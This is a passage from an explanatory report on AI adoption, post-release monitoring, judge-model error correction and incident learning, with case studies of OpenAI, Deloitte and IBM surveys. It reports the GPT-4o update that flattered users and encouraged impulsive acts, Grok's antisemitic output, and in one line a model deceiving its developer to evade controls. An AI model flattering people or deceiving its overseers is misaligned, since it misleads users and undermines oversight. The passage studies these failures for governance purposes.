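The best path is therefore gradual, and usually slow at first. In the economists' example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology couldn't switch back. Twenty years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because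 a disaster would do more damage, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the larger gains to come. These numbers are illustrative, and the economists urge caution in interpreting the results.

Companies in the model adopt too fast because they count only their own share of the damage. A tax equal to the expected damage borne by others would correct this, but it would have to differ between industries. A cruder policy is to let low-risk industries adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait.

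*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which society discovers harm from AI only by using it. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so nobody learns anything by waiting.

If society can reverse its decision, this favours faster adoption. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. Full adoption is worthwhile if:

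b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if AI proves safe. With the numbers from the company's tool, the expected result in the first period is a loss of £1.4 million. There is an 80% chance that the tool is sound and earns another £2 million in the second period, which adds £1.6 million on average. Ignoring discounting, the total is a gain of £0.2 million, so a launch that is expected to lose money at first can still be worthwhile because the company learns whether to keep the tool. If the company could never withdraw the tool, it would do better not to launch it, given the same numbers.

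Gans compares both kinds of learning with a world in which nobody can learn anything. "Optimists" here expect AI to do more good than harm on current evidence, and "pessimists" expect the opposite:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Learning without use | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

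The models differ mainly because they make different assumptions about learning, and a company can learn in both ways. It can learn from replaying old chats without putting customers at risk, so it has reason to wait for the results. A pilot shows how customers react, which the company may not be able to learn any other way. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might help people learn, but leave such experiments to future work.

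Neither model quite describes a pilot. In Gans's reversible case, a trial covering 5% of the economy has only a 5% chance of revealing harm, so the best choice is always to adopt everywhere or nowhere. The company's pilot did much better, catching 80% of faults while risking 5% of the loss.

How much a pilot reveals depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a full release would involve 100,000 conversations, so a 5% pilot has 5,000. The pilot has a 99% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, but only a 5% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 100,000. A small pilot can therefore reveal common faults while exposing few people, but the chance of revealing a very rare fault is roughly proportional to the number of people exposed.

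In a newspaper-style article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. Partial adoption can be the best choice in the irreversible version of his model, so this advice fits that version better than the reversible one.

Companies may still run too few of these experiments. Gans cites other economists' finding that companies generally have less incentive than society to learn about AI's harms. A retailer that pays for a 16,000-conversation pilot and finds a fault in its supplier's model protects its own customers, but other retailers using the same model benefit only if the first retailer discloses the fault.

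## What do companies measure after release, and what do they miss?

A fault that is too rare to show up in a pilot can still harm people after release, so companies need to keep measuring. Suppose the retailer's assistant now gives 10,000 answers a week. Its managers could track five kinds of measure:

| Kind | Example at the retailer | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Chats finished without a handover to staff | Customers who gave up |
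| Benefit | Waiting time, cost per chat | Costs that fall on customers |
| Output quality | Share of answers that are wrong | Which wrong answers hurt somebody |
| Harm | Customers overcharged, personal data leaked | Harm that nobody reports |
| Governance | Days to approve a use, exceptions granted, hours to detect and stop a fault | Whether the decisions were good |

Companies that measure how long approvals take should count from when a team first asks, because filling in the forms can take weeks. The number of exceptions, or permissions to skip a rule (by launching before a review, for example), is hard to interpret. A rise may mean that the rule is too strict or that managers are too lenient, and if there are none, people may have stopped asking.

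The longer a company takes to detect and stop a fault, the more people the fault can harm. But a company can measure this time only for faults it eventually finds, so its average will probably be too low.

### Why use and satisfaction say little about safety

Use and satisfaction are easy to measure because software can record both automatically, but satisfied customers don't always mean the assistant acted correctly. A customer whom it overcharges may never notice and may give the chat five stars. A customer who talks it into an undeserved discount will be delighted, and someone who is correctly told they can't have a refund may give it one star. Many users also enjoy flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025.

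Benefits are easier to measure than harm. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of 66 respondents with agents in a pilot or full use, 80% said they had built them to raise productivity and 12% to reduce risk. Teams can time a task with and without the agent, but they may need a long time to tell whether it has reduced risk. One team, for example, gets feedback on its insurance agent's mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

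### Checking thousands of answers

The retailer can't have someone read every answer, so it has to combine cheaper methods.

**Random sampling** gives the fairest estimate of how often the assistant is wrong. If 2% of answers are bad, an employee who reads 500 random answers will find about ten bad ones, and the estimated error rate will have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Like a small pilot, the sample will usually miss rare faults.

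**User reports** can reveal problems that nobody at the company thought of, but only if users notice them and bother to complain.

**Automatic filters** can check every answer. The retailer could block any reply that quotes a price missing from its database, but this wouldn't catch a real price quoted for the wrong product. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use filters in layers. Fast filters screen messages in real time, slower ones examine suspicious conversations afterwards, and developers periodically review the logs for patterns. Only the fast filters can stop an answer before the customer sees it.

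**A second model acting as a judge** can grade whole conversations against a list of criteria, as it can in tests before release.

Most teams still rely on people to check outputs. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% used human checks, 52% used a model to judge outputs and 42% used fixed rules, though only 31 people answered that question. Every team they interviewed that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. Some sent answers to experts when the judge's confidence was low, and had people check a random sample of the high-confidence answers. The random sample can reveal mistakes the judge makes with high confidence.

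### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are bad. The judge catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones:

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 200 | 160 |
| Good | 9,800 | 294 |
| Total | 10,000 | 454 |

The judge flags 4.54% of answers, more than twice the share that are actually bad. About 65% of the flags (294 of 454) are false alarms. There are 49 good answers for every bad one, so even a low error rate on good answers produces many false alarms.

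If the retailer knows the judge's error rates, it can recover the true figure. With b as the share of bad answers, the flagged share is:

0.80b + 0.03(1 − b) = 0.0454

Solving for b gives:

b = (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.0154 / 0.77 = 0.02, or 2%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and shows how to calculate the margin of error. To use the correction, the retailer must first estimate the 80% and the 3% from a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked.

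That sample has to be large. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error on the 2% of about three percentage points either way if people mark 200 good answers, which makes the estimate nearly useless. With 2,000 good answers, the margin is about one point. But if people read 2,000 random answers and counted the bad ones, it would be only about 0.6 points. Using the judge to estimate the rate therefore makes sense mainly if the retailer can reuse the marked sample for many weeks or has a more accurate judge.

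The judge is much better for finding bad answers. An employee who reads the 454 answers it flagged will find 160 bad ones, compared with about nine in 454 random answers.

Managers could also misread trends if they rely on the raw flag rate. If the share of bad answers doubled to 4%, the judge would flag 6.08% of all answers, an increase of only a third.

The correction can also mislead after a model update. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about using one set of error rates to compare two models when the judge's accuracy differs between them. Suppose the retailer's supplier releases a version that is still wrong 2% of the time but writes in a new style, and the judge now wrongly flags 4% of its good answers. The judge would flag 5.52% of all answers, and the old correction would lower that only to about 3.3%, still above the true 2%. The managers might then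 roll back a version that was no worse than the last.

### When nothing sets off the alarm

If a check never flags anything, no correction can recover the true rate of faults from its results. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports this problem in the automatic quality check of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The researchers, who work at the AI company Lumivate, compared the check's results with human reviews of the same conversations. Software generated the conversations, so the results don't show how often real customers encounter these faults.

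In one batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, but the automatic check had caught only two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, but reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The AI judge had flagged many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, the judge scored 113 under brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

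In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before confirming. The judge also classified this case under brand voice.

A company can look for gaps like this by planting faults. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends putting controlled faults into realistic work and checking whether the wider system detects them, limits the damage and recovers. To test the judge, the alarm and the staff together, the retailer could plant 50 wrong prices in test chats and count how many lead to an alert that somebody acts on.

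### Why people still report so many failures

The best large study of what automatic monitoring misses is Microsoft's *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined hundreds of thousands of incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. They also read a smaller set of severe cases in detail to classify the symptoms and causes.

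| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitor reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (arbitrary units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The generative AI monitors therefore missed more incidents and raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues point out that many of the services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service. The monitoring may have improved since 2024.

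An "incident" here means a problem with the service, whether or not it harms anyone. Among the severe incidents, 49.8% were mainly slowdowns or outages, 35.7% were failures to deploy something, and 14.5% were bad outputs, such as nonsense or harmful text that a content filter let through. The service returned these bad outputs without an error message, so a monitor that tracks speed and crashes would not detect them, and users often had to report them.

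The 38.3% excludes failures that nobody noticed, so we can't use it to work out what share of all failures the monitors caught. It also comes from a company with unusually good engineering resources. A retailer that relies on standard uptime monitoring would probably miss a larger share of its assistant's bad answers.

### How many companies monitor their systems?

In a 2025 survey by the publisher Gradient Flow, 48% of respondents said their organisation monitored AI systems in production for accuracy, misuse and drift (changes in performance over time), but only 16% said it had tools for reporting AI incidents. The survey's 351 participants were recruited partly through newsletters and advertising, and its sponsor, Pacific AI, sells AI governance products.

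Gradient Flow gives the share of small companies that monitor as 9% in its key findings but 29% in its closing section. Small companies are less likely to monitor on either figure, but neither is safe to quote alone. Only 30% of organisations had generative AI in production, so some that didn't monitor may have had nothing to monitor yet.

More recent surveys cover control over AI more than monitoring. ISACA, a professional association for fields such as IT audit, security and privacy, polled more than 3,400 professionals in those fields for *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026). 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Someone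 else in the company may know how to stop the system, but that doesn't help much if the person who spots the fault doesn't know whom to call.

ISACA also found that 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions before they happen, while 20% didn't know how people oversee AI decisions. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 managers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, losing control or losing track of agents' permissions. 45% of managers believed their staff used AI output without checking it. These are managers' impressions, but they fit EY's finding that only 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents and recover from problems.

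Deployers also depend on what developers monitor. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five made only vague commitments. Developers may do more than they publish, but deployers can't rely on monitoring they don't know about.

### What counts as an incident?

Companies that monitor well can still report very different numbers of incidents because they define incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. The definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, which can include violations of rights and harm to communities. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" has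 a higher threshold for many harms, including injuries.

Suppose a fault in a café chain's ordering agent makes it confirm drinks containing milk for 100 customers who have just mentioned a dairy allergy. Baristas catch 90 of the orders in time. Nine customers have a mild reaction, and one has a severe reaction and goes to hospital.

| Definition | Orders that count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | All harm and near harm | 100 |
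| OECD | The ten customers who became ill | 10 |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | The customer in hospital | 1 |
| Reportable under Article 73 | None, because an ordering agent isn't normally high-risk | 0 |

The table counts each order as a separate incident. If each fault counted as one incident, however many people it affected, the first three totals would all be 1. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an unsolved problem.

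Real cases can be hard to classify. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler after the company relaxed its safety filters. The episode clearly meets the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident. Under the OECD's definition, someone has to decide whether the posts harmed a community or violated rights, and under the EU's, whether they breached a law protecting fundamental rights.

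The way an organisation collects incidents can affect its count even more than the way it defines them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, despite its narrower definition. The OECD collects news reports automatically in many languages, while the database relies on human editors and covers English-language media best. Neither would usually record a retailer overcharging a few customers.

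Surveys of companies also define AI incidents differently. Stanford HAI and McKinsey used the OECD's definition in a survey of business leaders, and the share who said their organisation had experienced an incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. EY's two surveys used other definitions, and their figures were 36% and 99%. All three surveys covered different companies, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the definitions. But a company that wants to compare its record over time should at least keep its definition fixed.

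### Near misses

The 90 orders that baristas caught at the café contain most of the information about the fault, but a company that records only harm would leave them out. If each faulty order had a 10% chance of making someone ill, a company that waited for the first illness would need ten faulty orders, on average, to discover a problem that the first could have revealed.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries have them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of US aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the regulator. But the FCA wants firms to report significant near misses, and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, even if nobody is hurt.

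Deciding what to record is difficult. If a filter blocks 500 bad replies a day, writing a separate report on each would make the useful reports hard to find. The retailer could count routine blocks automatically and write a report only when a new kind of error appears or when a person catches an error that every automatic check missed.

People also have reasons not to report problems. An employee may fear blame for approving a bad draft, and a company may worry that a written record will help somebody sue it. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability, as aviation does. A single company can't change the law, but it can promise not to punish honest reports. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends easy reporting channels, protection for people who raise concerns, and a routine for turning reports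 into new tests and rules. The retailer could add a "this draft is wrong" button that saves the conversation, and have somebody review the saved cases every week.

### Logs and privacy

To investigate any of this, a company needs logs of what the customer wrote, what the assistant looked up, which model version it used and what it did next. Those logs can also contain addresses, complaints and health information, such as the café customers' allergies, so the detail that helps a company find faults can also make a leak more damaging. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

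Masking personal details helps protect privacy, but it can remove evidence needed to investigate incidents. If the retailer masks order numbers, its engineers can't tell whether the assistant opened the wrong customer's order. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised data. A better compromise may be to replace each order number with a code that only a small investigation team can reverse.

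Deleting logs quickly also protects customers, but some faults take a long time to surface. In the example of a release to 1% of customers, where few people complained, the fifth report took 50 days to arrive. If the retailer deleted every chat after 30 days, it would have lost many of the early cases by then and couldn't find all the customers it owed money. It could instead delete the text of ordinary chats after 30 days, keep flagged chats for longer, and keep a short record of each price quoted and charged. That record would let it find overcharged customers without keeping everything they wrote.

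## What do companies change after something goes wrong?

When the retailer's assistant overcharged a customer, the company could respond in three ways. It could correct the single case by refunding the difference. It could fix the system, as it did by restricting the assistant to prices from the live database. It could also change the rule that let the error through, which was the plan to stop reading drafts after two weeks regardless of what staff had found in them.

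Only fixing the system and changing the rule count as learning. The retailer owes the customer a refund, but paying it leaves the next customer just as likely to be quoted a wrong price. Restricting the assistant to live prices prevents one kind of error. Requiring staff to keep reading drafts until two weeks pass without a wrong price can also catch faults that nobody has seen yet. This rule change is easy to skip, though, because by then the retailer has repaid the customer and the assistant seems to work.

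A company can also promise to learn without making amends. Air Canada said it would update the chatbot that had misled Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares, but it didn't grant the refund. A tribunal later ordered it to pay about C$812, according to Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*

### How to review an incident

Suppose the assistant now handles 10,000 chats a week, and a customer complains that it quoted the wrong price for a sale item.

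Someone should save the evidence before anything is changed. They should copy the chat, the order record, the assistant's instructions, the model version and the prices in the database at the time, and suspend any automatic deletion of old chats. An engineer who patches the fault first may never be able to reproduce it. Copying takes minutes, so it needn't delay stopping the harm. In this case, stopping the harm means having staff answer price questions until the review is over.

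The retailer then uses its record of prices quoted and charged to find and refund the other customers the assistant overcharged.

Next, reviewers write a timeline of when the fault began, when anyone first saw a sign of it, and when it stopped. They might learn that two employees had refunded customers for the same fault a week earlier without telling anyone, which would show that the retailer has a reporting problem as well as a pricing problem.

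The reviewers also ask why each safeguard failed. Perhaps the test set contained no sale prices, the filter checked only that a price existed somewhere in the database, and the refund form had no box for "the assistant was wrong". Blaming one person's carelessness is not enough, because someone else will eventually be careless too.

The review should produce a short list of changes, each with a deadline and a person responsible for it. The failed chats also go into the fixed test set.

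Finally, somebody has to check that the changes worked. Suppose the retailer's assistant misquoted two prices a week on average before the fix. A week with no misquotes is weak evidence that the fix worked, because about 14% of weeks would have had none anyway. By the rule of three, the retailer needs about 15,000 chats in a row without a misquote, or ten to eleven days' worth, to rule out the old error rate with 95% confidence.

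A company should also compare the results after a fix with the long-run average, not with the week that prompted the review. If that week was unusually bad, with six wrong prices, the next will probably look much better even if the fix did nothing.

Replaying the failed chats is faster. If the old version gets the price wrong in 30 of 100 replays and the new one in none, the fix almost certainly works for those chats. The retailer still needs to watch live use for side effects, such as the assistant transferring too many customers to staff.

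### OpenAI's sycophancy episode

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it "sycophantic", or too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which made the model more likely to give the kinds of answer people rated highly. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

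The company then put the update through its usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Generally good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Experiment with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The company had to choose between good metrics and the testers' vague unease. It relied on the metrics, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

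The user experiment was never likely to catch this fault, because it checked whether users were pleased, and training had already rewarded the model for pleasing them. The testers' doubts were the only evidence that didn't depend on user approval, and the company didn't give them enough weight to stop the launch.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored the results for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but OpenAI did most of its monitoring after everyone had the update. A slower release would have exposed far fewer people during those two days.

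In its first explanation, published that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the longer account, which he compared to a good outage postmortem, the review engineers write after a service fails.

In that account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its user experiments, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Most importantly, it promised to change its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user experiment looked good.

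#### Did the changes hold?

OpenAI clearly started measuring sycophancy, which it had previously missed, and there is fairly good evidence that it kept doing so. The GPT-5 system card, the public description of that model's safety testing, included sycophancy results when it was published in August 2025. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the measure and collected the data itself, and GPT-5 was a different model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the launch process.

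It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now gives more weight to testers' doubts. The best evidence would be OpenAI holding back an update because testers felt uneasy, even though users liked it. It came close to this in 2026, when it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks over a problem its existing tests had missed. But by then staff use had revealed specific failures, which are much easier to act on than a feeling that something is off.

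### Deloitte's invented references

Deloitte, a consultancy, is an example of a deployer that can be compared before and after an incident. In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired it for about A$440,000 to review the system that checks whether welfare recipients meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its report in July 2025. In August the *Australian Financial Review* asked about four academic sources in the report that appeared to be wrong. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to CFO Dive.

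Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the finance department on 2 September. Before using AI to analyse the system's code, Deloitte had given the employment department a proposal covering the tools, risks and safeguards, and the department had agreed after its own assessment. The false citations came from a different use at the end of the project, when staff used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

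The use that looked risky therefore got the most careful approval, but a routine formatting job caused the damage. A company that sorts uses into risk tiers can easily make the same mistake, because tidying footnotes seems low-risk.

Deloitte fixed the report fairly thoroughly. It checked the rest of the text, found more errors and agreed to a partial refund. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) notes that a corrected version replaced the original on 26 September.

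Deloitte's other changes are much less clear, partly because its explanations differ. In September it said the team had received training on checking AI output against sources, and that a review had corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology to the employment department on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both explanations could be true if staff did a review but not the one company policy required.

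Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If reviewers looked at the citations and missed the invented ones, Deloitte needs a better check, such as finding every source in a library catalogue. If they skipped the proper review, Deloitte needs a way to stop reports from going out without it. The apology mentions "appropriate actions" but doesn't name any.

#### It happened again

In October 2026 readers found references to nonexistent sources in another Deloitte report, this time for Western Australia's government. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a A$166,000 analysis of merging three universities, which also contained wrong totals. In one case, the report gave A$399 million as the sum of two costs that added up to A$659 million. Deloitte called the false references minor errors. The government said it had been told that the mistakes didn't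 affect the findings, but it still wants a refund.

Deloitte probably finished this report after the first case became public. The state announced the study in July 2025, according to the University of Western Australia's *WA University Sector Review*. Times Higher Education's *University merger ‘on the cards’ in Western Australia* reports that the study was due at the end of the year and arrived late. The exact date of Deloitte's part is uncertain.

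Deloitte writes so many reports that two bad ones can't establish its error rate, and it may have become more careful on average. But whatever it changed evidently didn't stop invented references from reaching a customer, and looking up each source would have caught them. Deloitte also disclosed in the second report that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, which gives readers a reason to check the report, though they still have to do the checking themselves.

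The federal government responded by planning standard contract clauses, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The clauses would require contractors to be open about their use of AI and make them fully responsible for their work whether or not they used it. This would give every contractor a stronger reason to check their work, but the clauses don't specify how to check it.

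### How common is learning?

IBM (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Of these, 80% said an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations, or about a third of all organisations surveyed, reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response.

The 40% may not be too low. Some incidents need only a repair to the system, and rewriting the policy after every incident would soon make it impossible to follow. Changing the policy may also not affect what staff do. But these incidents were serious enough to reach senior leaders, so it is a little surprising that most led to no policy change.

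It may also be unclear who should make the change. Almost all the executives (98%) said that someone at board level was formally responsible for AI risk. Yet when IBM asked who was responsible for bad outcomes from AI agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

IBM also asked what organisations do when they want to deploy AI before their governance is ready. It found that 56% continue within agreed risk limits while governance adapts, and 33% delay until it is ready. Continuing within limits is close to test-measure-learn governance and can be sensible if someone enforces the limits. IBM sells AI governance software, so it benefits if companies feel underprepared.

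Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March and found that only one in five organisations had a tested plan for responding to AI incidents. Nearly three in four were giving AI agents access to their data and processes. The one in five may understate how ready companies are, because Grant Thornton sells advisory services and, as it points out, nearly every organisation already has plans for cyberattacks that would carry over to AI. But a cyberattack plan probably won't start when an assistant quotes the wrong price, because that error sets off no alarm.

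#### What companies do in public

Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses to AI incidents using 9,705 entries from three public databases, each represented by one news article. An AI model extracted the reported responses and sorted them into 32 types. It found responses in about 71% of the entries, and the researchers classified 6,893 of them. The ranges below show how the results varied between the databases:

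| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or market restrictions | 13–16% |
| Training and support | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

An entry can appear in several rows, and courts, regulators and others carried out some of these responses. The model had only the names of the types, without their definitions, so it may have counted both a regulator's inquiry and a company's own review as an "investigation".

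Two people independently labelled 300 entries to check the model's sorting. The model's labels matched each person's more closely (0.76 and 0.81) than the two people's labels matched each other (0.66), on a pooled measure where 1 means identical labels. This suggests that the model's labels are reasonable, but that the types are hard to tell apart.

The study's bigger limitation is its reliance on news articles. Journalists report lawsuits but rarely hear about a new test or a retrained model, so the study probably understates how often companies fix their systems. It also counts promises as responses without checking whether companies kept them. Denial looks rare partly because a company that stays silent seldom makes the news.

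Companies may also soon go back on the changes they promise. The technology news site CNET issued corrections to more than half of its AI-written stories and told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to generate articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. That could be sensible if CNET had fixed the problems by then, but otherwise it would be a broken promise.

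### Why learning fails

Blaming one person is often the quickest way to close an incident. After a lawyer in Utah filed a document citing a case that ChatGPT had invented, the law firm dismissed the clerk who had prepared the document, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. The dismissal may have been fair, but it wouldn't stop another clerk's false citation from reaching a court. It also teaches other staff to keep quiet about mistakes they could still correct. A company can promise not to punish people who report errors honestly and still discipline those who hide or ignore them.

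Legal risk makes companies careful about what they write down. In its September letter, Deloitte explained the errors but argued that they had no material adverse impact of the kind covered by the contract's "significant event" clause. A firm in that position has a reason to describe its mistakes as small, even though a review has to describe them fully to be useful. Some companies have lawyers run the review to protect its findings from disclosure in court, but this can also keep the findings from the engineers who need them.

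Customers can become defensive too, because they may not want to learn how bad a report is after paying for it and relying on it. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes fake studies in a healthcare report for a Canadian province. Internal emails later showed that Deloitte had helped the government draft its response to journalists investigating the report, according to *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026).

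Suppliers often hold the evidence a deployer needs to investigate a failure. If the retailer's assistant starts misquoting prices, the cause could be the retailer's new instructions or an unannounced model update from the supplier. In IBM's survey, 54% of executives acknowledged gaps or limitations in how their governance covered AI used by key suppliers and partners, and only 21% said they continuously monitored the risks of outside AI. The retailer can log the model version, rerun its tests, and ask for a contract that requires the supplier to help with investigations.

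Even a good review usually helps only the company that wrote it. Stanciuc notes that KPMG and PwC, two of Deloitte's main rivals, also had problems with AI-written reports in 2026, after Deloitte's first case had made headlines worldwide. They already knew that AI could invent references, but they couldn't have learned from headlines which checks had failed at Deloitte or what would have worked better.

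OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode is more useful to other companies because it describes the training signal, the tests and the decision to overrule the testers. Any company that judges its assistant by customer ratings can check for the same weakness. But OpenAI had little choice about admitting the fault, since millions of people had seen it, whereas the retailer could keep its pricing error private.

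## Do companies with more governance have fewer incidents?

Nobody has good evidence either way. To answer the question by observation, a researcher would need to pick companies with strong and weak governance without knowing which had suffered incidents, count incidents the same way in both groups, and adjust for how much AI each company uses. The usually cited studies skip at least one of these steps, and some include only companies or systems that had already failed.

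### A study in which every company had a breach

The most quoted figures come from IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sponsored the study and analysed the results, sells some of the security products that the results favour.

In the study, 68% of the organisations had no finished policy for governing AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) splits this into 35% with no policy and 33% still writing one. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) omits this distinction and reports all 68% as having no policy. About 21% of the organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, and 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls, such as limits on which employees can access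 a model.

These numbers sound like evidence that policies and access controls prevent breaches. But every organisation in the study had a breach, so the 68% says nothing about risk until we know how many companies in general lack a policy. If that share is x, the breach rate of companies without a policy, divided by the rate of companies with one, is:

(0.68 / x) ÷ (0.32 / (1 − x))

| Share of all companies without a finished policy | Breach rate without a policy, compared with having one |
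|---|---|
| 50% | About twice as high |
| 68% | The same |
| 80% | About half as high |

The study can't be used to calculate x because it included only companies that had a breach. The nearest available figure is from BSI, the British standards and certification company, whose *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme. If the other 62% had no finished policy, the breach rate among companies without one would be about 1.3 times the rate among companies with one. This estimate is very weak because a programme isn't the same as a policy and the two samples differ.

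IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) claimed that ungoverned AI systems "are more likely to be breached". That may well be true, but the report sampled only breached organisations, so it can't show this.

#### A comparison inside the sample

The access-control figures allow a slightly better comparison. Of the 602 organisations, 40%, or about 241, applied access controls to their AI models and data. About 126 organisations had an AI-related incident, and only about ten of them had proper controls. That leaves roughly 231 with controls among the 476 that were breached in some other way. So about half of that group lacked access controls for AI, compared with 92% of the organisations that had an AI-related incident.

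This is at least a real difference between two groups, and it makes sense, because someone who can't reach a model can't easily steal from it. But the two percentages seem to come from different questions. "Proper" controls meant both role-based access and multifactor authentication on the models, a stricter standard than applying some access controls. If many of the other organisations had weak controls, the gap would shrink. People may also judge their controls more harshly after a breach, and so be less likely to call them proper.

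#### Changes between the two years

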